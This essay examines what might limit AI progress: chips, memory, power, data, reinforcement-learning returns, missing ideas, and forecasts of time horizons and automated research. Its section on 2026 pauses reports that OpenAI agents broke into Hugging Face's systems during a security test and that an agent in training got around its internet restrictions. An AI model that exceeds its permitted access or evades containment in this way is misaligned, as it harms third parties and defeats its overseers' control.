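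Capital doesn't yet seem to be the main bottleneck. In August, a case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. The October sell-off may make it harder to raise money, but when the four firms reported the results that set it off, only Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026. It cut $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, which left it with more money than it could use straight away.

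### Chips and memory

The bottleneck in chip production has already moved once. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, nearly all of which was done by TSMC. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Investment in a known technique relieved the shortage quickly, as we would expect from the argument for industrial-scale progress.

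Memory then became scarcer. All three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have sold nearly everything they can make. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, and even for the ASML machines that print the finest circuit patterns. If buyers are already willing to finance their supplier's factory, more money alone probably won't produce much more memory this year.

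The shortage also makes each chip more expensive. Memory accounted for about two thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024. The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones, cars and game consoles, so AI demand has raised prices in those industries too.

Advanced logic chips may be the next bottleneck. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and AI will take a larger share of the most advanced production. So far AI companies have been able to outbid phone makers for logic chips, but they will no longer be able to expand this way as their share grows. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five.

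These three components are poor substitutes for one another. A company with twice as much packaging capacity still can't finish more chips without more memory. The growth of chip supply therefore depends on the slowest part, as growth did in BASF's ammonia plant. Relieving one shortage may increase output only until the next one appears.

### Power and construction

AI data centres can draw tens of gigawatts in total, about as much as the state of New York at peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The energy efficiency of chips rises by about 40 percent a year, but computing power per dollar has improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips still needs roughly as much electricity as before. If spending on chips grows by 77 percent a year for three and a half years, as in the example above, the chips installed annually by the end of that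 period will need more than seven times as much power as those installed this year.

There is little sign so far that electricity has stopped the largest projects. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, faster than power because chips have become more efficient. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips.

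Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Companies can sometimes restart an old plant, as they are doing at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the country has a limited number of closed plants worth reopening, so this is another one-time gain.

A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Companies can work much faster when they have to. xAI, for example, finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days. Companies can also build a large site in stages and use the first buildings before the rest are ready. Microsoft's late deliveries show that even a company with enough money can face delays.

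### Do larger projects slow investment down?

The time it takes to build things could slow spending even if every project eventually succeeds. Epoch AI argues that investors want to see the results of one expansion before they pay for the next, and that each expansion takes longer to produce results because it needs larger and slower projects. The table gives its estimates:

| Investment by one company | Main task | Time from plan to use |
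|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

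Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year on average. If a company's first tenfold increase takes three years, and each later one takes a year longer than the one before, four increases take 3 + 4 + 5 + 6, or 18 years, instead of 12. The company's growth slows steadily from 2.2-fold a year during the first increase to 1.5-fold a year during the fourth, even though it never runs out of money and no project fails.

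When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The estimate is rough. The same article later uses a delay of eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and suggests it might be only four. Companies can shorten the delay by applying for permits before they have the money, or by building several parts at once. Investors might also learn to judge a model's likely revenue from its test results, before customers use it.

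Events since then give the argument mixed support. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, so its spending has sped up. Google had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. Neither company is waiting to see how one data centre performs before ordering the next. But investors' behaviour in the October sell-off fits the argument, and a company that has to sell shares or borrow needs their approval more than one that can rely on its profits.

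### Data

A larger training run also needs more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best amount of text grows with the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year for four years, it increases 625 times. A company would then need 25 times as much text, and the web isn't growing nearly that fast.

Besides reusing text and buying practice tasks, companies can have a model solve many problems and keep the answers that a program marks as correct. But this shifts training from reading text toward reinforcement learning.

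### How much capability does reinforcement learning buy?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into capability. He started with a chart OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The chart showed how scores on a mathematics exam rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute the model used to think before answering.

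Giving the model 100 times as much compute for thinking raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord concluded that, in general, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as thinking does to produce the same gain.

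He then compared this with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Other researchers had estimated that the same gain takes about 1,000 times more thinking. Doubling the number of factors of ten, from three to six, means that one such step would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

Companies still got good value at first because they had used so little of it. If pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs *r*, the total is 1 + *r*:

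| Reinforcement learning (*r*) | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the cost of training by 9 percent, while the last multiplies it by 5.5 for about the same gain in scores. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row of the table in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind and would soon have to get most of their gains by letting models think for longer. Companies pay for training once, but they pay for this extra thinking every time someone uses the model.

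If Ord is right, the rapid progress of the first reasoning models was partly another one-time gain. Compute would keep growing, but each doubling would add less to capability than past progress suggests. That would weaken the argument's link between inputs and progress.

His evidence is thin. It comes mainly from a few OpenAI charts, some without numbers on the axes, and mostly concerns one kind of mathematics test. The charts also show only the effect of more of the same training, not the effect of better practice problems or better methods, and companies have been spending heavily on both.

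The record since then doesn't show the slowdown that Ord expected from training. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In November 2026, more than a year after Ord's article, the trend was still close to a straight line. But this isn't a clean test, because longer thinking also raises scores, and Ord expected those gains to continue.

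Longer thinking has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even the slowest of these rates would offset a 30-fold increase in thinking costs in about a year and a half. Hardware is helping too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So even if Ord is right about reinforcement learning, he may have overestimated how much it will slow AI down.

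### Pauses in 2026

In 2026 some companies paused some of their training even though they had the money, the chips and a method that worked. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents, during a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

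OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. The company paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. In this case the company's own managers withheld permission, but a government could do so too, and for longer.

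A short pause has little effect on the long-run trend. At fivefold growth a year, a two-week delay makes the largest training run about 6 percent smaller. New chips keep arriving during the pause, so a company can make up some of the lost time with a larger run. A pause of many months would do more damage, because a company without new models may earn less and struggle to pay for its next data centre. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 depends on there being no serious "pacing" of the AI market.

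## Could AI stall until someone has a new idea?

If today's methods can't produce some essential ability, extra chips will only produce better versions of systems that lack it, and progress towards that ability will have to wait for a new idea. A company can end a pause in training when it chooses, but it can't schedule the discovery that would end this wait.

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated how much a single idea can matter. They argued about sudden leaps, but their disagreement is also relevant to stalls, because if finding an idea causes a leap, the lack of it may have been holding the field back.

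### The cases on each side

Christiano argued for smooth progress in a discussion with Ngo and colleagues. He believes that making a technology valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a technology when the rewards are larger. He therefore thinks a small amount of work rarely produces a large gain in a big industry.

Yudkowsky agrees that valuable technology often takes a lot of work, but he thinks core research teams often don't grow well beyond 50 people, and that a breakthrough doesn't always have a weaker predecessor that could do much of the same work. In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), one of his main examples was the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows if it leads to 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the shrinking reaction is about 22,000 times smaller and the growing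 one about 22,000 times larger, although the two reactors are almost identical.

His other examples follow the same pattern. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but none that flew 80 percent slower. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, astonished specialists who had already seen the first AlphaFold. Yudkowsky concluded that important advances often come from areas where so few people had invested that their work didn't overlap.

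Christiano replied that the first version of a technology usually has little effect, as with the Wright brothers' aircraft. He also predicted that DeepMind had put far more people on AlphaFold than its competitors had on their own systems. He accepted that an AI project may suddenly start working when its developers learn a known trick, but the leading projects have already adopted the easy improvements.

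They also disagreed about human intelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers are trying to make AI useful and would notice a valuable ability much earlier.

Other participants asked whether the history of technology is relevant at all. Rob Bensinger argued that nobody in 1800 could have estimated the power of a nuclear bomb from the sizes of ships and bridges. Rohin Shah replied that a forecaster can start with the historical frequency of sudden leaps, perhaps 5 percent, and raise it if the details suggest something as new as nuclear physics, but he saw no such detail in AI. Holden Karnofsky added that anyone who thinks a leap is likely merely because physics allows it would also have to believe many startups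 that promise to transform their industries.

Nate Soares then summarised the disagreement. Christiano thinks AI already has basically all the fundamental insights it needs, and that its equivalent of the Wright brothers' flight was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition neural network. Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing. The history of other industries can't settle this, because it doesn't show which insights general intelligence requires.

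### Where does a field end?

A reader of the debate shared Yudkowsky's doubt about where to draw the boundary of a field. Few people worked on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but the field was fairly crowded if you count balloons and airships. A successful startup may also be in a crowded industry but alone in its niche. After any surprise, a defender of the theory could say that the relevant field was the small one.

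Christiano answered that his prediction also covers goals as broad as making money. A technology that few people work on sometimes overtakes the best existing way of doing something important, but he thinks such cases make up a minority of progress.

Christiano also says that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces. In a small field, nobody pays attention to it until it has moved ahead, but in a large field investors usually notice it earlier and spend heavily on it. A forecaster can then plot the progress of both technologies and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. His examples are solar power, digital computers and early cars.

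This is a good reply to someone who fears a surprise, but it doesn't rule out a stall, because the forecaster can only plot the second line once somebody has had the idea and begun to develop it. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, though unlikely within five.

In a later session, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Its closest predecessor would have needed about four times as many, by an outside estimate. Yudkowsky saw this as a jump in one of the most important areas of AI. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning these games from so little play, so a jump was not very surprising.

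Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view therefore requires the research that leads to transformative AI to be mainstream, and Christiano agreed that it does. He said his view would be in trouble if clever insights in uncrowded areas produced big AI applications. Developments since then have mostly fit his view, because OpenAI was already a leading laboratory when it introduced ChatGPT and the first reasoning model.

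### The Transformer and machine translation

Machine translation is a useful test because researchers changed its basic method twice in a few years and measured the results on the same texts. Until the mid-2010s, the best systems used statistics to join translations of short phrases. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google translated whole sentences with an LSTM. Google began using a neural system in 2016, and its researchers introduced the Transformer a year later.

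Researchers scored these systems from 0 to 100 by how closely their output matched human translations. These are the published results for English to French:

| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 2014 | 37.0 |
| Sutskever's LSTM | 2014 | 34.8 |
| Google's neural system | 2016 | 39.9 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 41.8 |

The neural method started out worse than the best older system and overtook it within two years, as Christiano would expect. No single step was very large, and Christiano said that the Transformer is hard to see on a graph of translation quality over time.

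The Transformer's improvement over earlier systems is much easier to see on a graph of compute than on one of translation scores. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated from the original paper that the Transformer needed about 100 times less compute than earlier systems for English to German, and about 10 times less for English to French. Translation scores rise slowly with compute, so a change equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute may add only a few points.

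Christiano didn't expect more gains that large. He said it would surprise him if, within a few years, a clever idea helped even as much as a fourfold increase in compute. By a clever idea he meant one that took little work compared with the work already done on the problem. Yudkowsky expected more gains like the Transformer's. He suggested that an idea might work only slightly better at first but be four or ten times as efficient a few years later.

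The Transformer fits that description, since Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. In 2021 Christiano said that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was too small to count against him, and that it would surprise him if one innovation turned a method that wasn't scaling into one that was. The Transformer didn't quite do that, because LSTMs also improve with scale, but it came closer than he allowed.

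Reasoning models, which gave an estimated tenfold gain, may be a more recent exception to Christiano's fourfold limit. Whether they count as a clever idea in his sense depends on how much work OpenAI put into them, which the company hasn't published.

The comparison with LSTMs also shows that lacking an important idea can slow a field without stopping it. Ten times the compute cuts the removable part of an LSTM's error by about 14 percent, and that of an early-style Transformer by about 19 percent. If nobody had invented the Transformer or an equivalent, language models would still have improved, but more slowly. Companies might also have spent much less on them, which would have slowed progress further. So a smooth graph doesn't show that the field could have done without any particular idea.

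### The mathematics olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find predictions they disagreed on. One they found was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance. Christiano first said less than 4 percent, then raised his estimate to 8 percent after looking at old exam papers.

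In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability in Christiano's final estimate. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now consider Yudkowsky's view about twice as likely as Christiano's to be the better guide. This change is modest because it comes from one event.

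The medal also overstates how far the models had advanced. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. Christiano had separately given AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and these models did not solve it.

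Yudkowsky had thought that automated theorem proving might need a method that nobody had found yet, as computer Go had before AlphaGo. But Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the medal came from a general reasoning model rather than a narrow method built for the task. Christiano's forecast was too low, so in this case his way of reading trends didn't cause him to miss a coming stall.

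### What do today's critics think is missing?

The critics of current methods have different abilities in mind. Sutskever's main concern, in his 2025 interview with Patel, was how well models generalise, meaning how well they apply what they have learned to new situations. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Companies are running out of new text for pre-training.
2. Models need far more examples than people do, and high test scores don't reliably carry over to ordinary work.
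3. More training of the same kind won't fix this weakness.

Sutskever concludes that researchers need a new understanding of how to make models generalise. A leading language model trains on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million before adolescence. A teenager can also learn to drive in a few hours of practice. He thinks current methods will keep improving for some time but won't produce a system that learns like a person. He expected such a system to take another 5 to 20 years.

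The second premise is the best supported, but it doesn't establish the third. A company can compensate for slow learning with more data if it can collect or create enough. That works much better for programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts, than for a job where each attempt takes a month.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, and Patel emphasise continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. Their argument is:

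1. People become valuable employees by learning from their work over months.
2. A language model's internal numbers normally stay the same while people use it, so it doesn't build up experience in this way.
3. Written notes and longer inputs can't fully replace this kind of learning.

They infer that models will struggle to take over whole jobs even if they are very good at single tasks. The dispute is mostly about the third premise. Developers already give models files of notes and tools for searching earlier work, and nobody knows how much this can help. An engineer who forgot every project but kept perfect notes could still do a lot, though they would be less useful than a normal engineer.

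Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, makes a more basic objection:

1. Human-level intelligence requires a model of the physical world that can predict the results of actions.
2. Learning to predict text doesn't produce a good enough model of that kind.
3. Predicting every detail of a video isn't a practical alternative, because most details are unpredictable or irrelevant.

He therefore wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen and use that summary to plan. Even if he is right about robots, the second premise may not apply to software or mathematics, where most of the necessary information is already in symbols. Progress could then stall in physical work while continuing rapidly in AI research.

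To show that AI as a whole will stall, each critic would need to establish that the missing ability is necessary, that gradual improvement won't produce it, and that nobody will soon find another way. The arguments above are mostly about the second point.

### How long would a new idea take to arrive?

In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander challenges the last condition. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI needs a new paradigm, a basic change of approach, and asks how long that would take. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and Transformer language models to 2017. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something should last about as long again as it already has.

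The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to be any point in the gap between two breakthroughs. If *T* years have passed since the last one, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is:

*P* = *T*/(*T* + *t*)

For example, there is a 25 percent chance that at least three quarters of the gap is already over. In that case, the remaining wait is at most a third of the time that has passed. This gives the following forecasts:

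| Chance that the breakthrough has arrived | As large as the Transformer (9 years so far) | As large as deep learning (16 years so far) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | within 3 years | within 5 years |
| 50% | within 9 years | within 16 years |
| 75% | within 27 years | within 48 years |
| 90% | within 81 years | within 144 years |

Alexander emphasises the first row and points out that even people who expect AI to need a new paradigm should take short timelines seriously. But the same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance comparable to the Transformer, so it supports long timelines just as well.

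The forecast also depends on which breakthrough you count from. If you count from reasoning models in 2024, the median wait is only two years. The rule can also be wrong by decades. Alexander's list includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected the next breakthrough around 1985, but the next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. The next breakthrough also may not give AI the ability it lacks. If there is a 50 percent chance that it does, the chance of AI gaining that ability within three years falls from 25 percent to roughly 13 percent.

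Alexander thinks the rule is probably too pessimistic because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. If research effort has doubled every two years since 2017 and continues to do so, the field will do about as much research in the next two years as it has done since 2017. Applying the rule to total effort instead of time would then cut the median wait from nine years to about two.

However, most of the added researchers work on language models. Alexander himself says that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling up the current one still produces results. The number of people looking for alternatives may therefore have grown much more slowly than the field.

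His other argument is that a suitable idea may already exist. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, until one of these proposals lets progress continue from the same point at the same rate. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and companies now have the computers they would need.

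Freethink argues that the basic methods behind AI's recent breakthroughs existed by the 1990s, which gives this some support. Part of the long wait after 1967 was also for faster computers and more data. But Potter's estimates of long delays between ingredients and inventions are a reason not to assume that people have already had every useful idea.

A few months also seems optimistic for the search itself. Laboratories might need large experiments to tell which proposal works. They would also have to rebuild software and training procedures designed for Transformers. The replacement might not improve at the same rate, since the Transformer and the LSTM gain different amounts from the same increase in compute.

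### Tests that were meant to expose missing abilities

If gradual improvement can't produce an ability, scores on a good test of that ability should stay low as models grow. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its ARC-AGI-3 places the player in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them.

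The foundation reported these scores for the best models in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation uses this harness to compare models from different companies.

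This apparent leap may reflect steady improvement. In the S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues use for test scores, a model whose ability is far below a test's difficulty scores close to zero even as it improves, and its score then rises quickly as its ability approaches that difficulty. On such a curve, going from 0.50 to 30.16 percent takes about 4.5 units of progress, and reaching 62.7 percent takes another 1.4. The first rise took about four months and the second about six weeks, so the rate was roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores from two companies can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with steady improvement.

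On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working input. Better management of the model's information made up for most of its remaining weakness in these environments, with no change to the model. But a short game is much easier to keep track of than months of work, so the result doesn't show that notes can replace continual learning on the job.

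The scores also don't rule out that AI needed new ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their methods for outsiders to know whether the gains came from scale, better training data or a discovery. Companies could also practise on similar games once the foundation had announced the format. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected benchmark scores to keep improving, partly because developers would aim for high scores, and he thought people's own sense of how intelligent an AI is would be harder to fool.

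The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence. The model's results are evidence against the prediction that current systems would keep failing at unfamiliar games until somebody invented a different approach. They provide much less evidence about whether a model can run a laboratory for a year or control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Can AI find the ideas itself?

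A shortage of human ideas would matter less if AI systems could produce their own. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The 722 manuscripts can't be counted as 722 discoveries until mathematicians have examined them.

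Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. Mathematicians often have a known target, such as a conjecture that people have tried to prove for decades, and a reliable test of success. In that respect, proving a conjecture is more like industrial-scale progress than like searching for a new way to build AI. A correct proof may still require a very original idea, so the manuscripts are some evidence that AI can produce one when it has a specific statement to prove.

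Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied a task with a less certain target. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

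Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may judge a machine's version of their own project harshly. Companies have also released stronger models since then. But the contrast with mathematics fits the view that AI is better at reaching a given target than at deciding which experiments would answer an open question.

People would also need to recognise a good idea from an AI. No program can check a proposed successor to the Transformer the way Lean checks a proof, so a company would still have to use experimental compute to train models with it.

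## What do the different limits imply for AI timelines?

Forecasters who agree about how fast AI has improved can still disagree by decades about when it will reach a given level, because they expect different things to limit its progress. A shortage of chips, a shortage of researchers and a missing idea would each cause a delay of a different length.

### How the limit changes the date

Suppose that an AI company needs a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute to reach some level of capability. That is worth about 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose also that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. These inputs are illustrative, though they are close to recent estimates. The time needed is:

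*n* = log(1,000) / log(4 × 3) ≈ 2.8 years

Now let compute growth fall to 1.5-fold a year, which is roughly what better chips alone would provide if spending stopped growing. The delay depends on what happens to efficiency:

| Assumption | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 |
| Only compute slows | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 |
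| Efficiency slows in proportion to compute | 1.5-fold | 1.38-fold | 9.5 |
| Compute slows, but AI researchers speed up efficiency | 1.5-fold | 9-fold | 2.7 |

"In proportion" refers to logarithms. Log 1.5 is about 29 percent of log 4, so efficiency grows by a factor of 3^0.29, or 1.38. Therefore, even if we knew exactly how many chips the industry would make, the gain could take anywhere from 2.7 to 9.5 years.

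A missing idea affects the forecast differently, because the wait for it is added to these figures. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI first needs a discovery as large as the Transformer, and that the wait for it follows Alexander's rule. If nothing else slows, the median stays at 2.8 years, since in 70 percent of cases there is no wait. But the time needed for a 90 percent chance of reaching the gain rises from 2.8 years to about 21.

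If the discovery is certain to be needed, the median rises to about 12 years, and the middle half of outcomes falls between 6 and 30 years. Adding the two periods may be too pessimistic, because companies can keep buying chips while researchers look for the idea.

### METR's time horizons

Many forecasters measure AI capability by the length of the tasks that AI can do, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

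METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completes about a third, always fails another third, and sometimes completes the rest.

The 2025 paper found a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster recently. In a chart of METR's results by the writer Dror Poleg, the doubling time is about 188 days over the whole period but 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated estimates, puts it at about 3.5 months for recent models. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

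METR can no longer measure the best models well. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters have since had to estimate longer horizons from other test scores, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work, partly because the people it timed didn't know the project as a professional would.

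In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such estimates with records of work inside AI companies. In those records, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's correction for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on index scores were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

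Some of this gap comes from how people measured the tasks. An expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors would. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. A slower trend would matter much more than the gap. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, though that is a short period.

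### A forecast in which compute is the limit

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start with two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *T*)

*Ȧ* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*Y* is the time horizon, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute and *E* is experimental compute. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is the Jones model with experimental compute in place of researchers, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments. This rules out self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone.

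After a while, *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, the growth rate of the time horizon is:

*g*(*Y*) = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

Here *ε* is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 0.45. They treat it as constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Everything that multiplies *g* is then constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, as in the example above, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would lengthen to about 24 months.

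If compute follows OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information, it grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

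To check whether *ε* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used the same methods with different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

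The result changes little when Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

The shorter doubling times since 2024 are harder to reconcile with the model. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, a faster trend requires faster growth in compute or a change the equations leave out. The arrival of reasoning models may have been such a change. The forecast is therefore most useful as an estimate of what happens if experiments are the bottleneck, and two families of models are not enough evidence that they are.

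### Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Its forecasters model compute and human researchers, but also expect AI systems to do a growing share of the research.

One of AI Futures Project's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

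Nobody knows the right horizon for that milestone, so in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the speed-up, *u* = 1 means no help at all, so the method extrapolates *u* − 1:

*u*(*t*) − 1 = (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up *u*₀ of 2, a doubling time *d* of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these values, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

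The wait depends heavily on the starting value. It is 13 months with the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, and 44 months with Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04.

In November the forecasters got new evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead.

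Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

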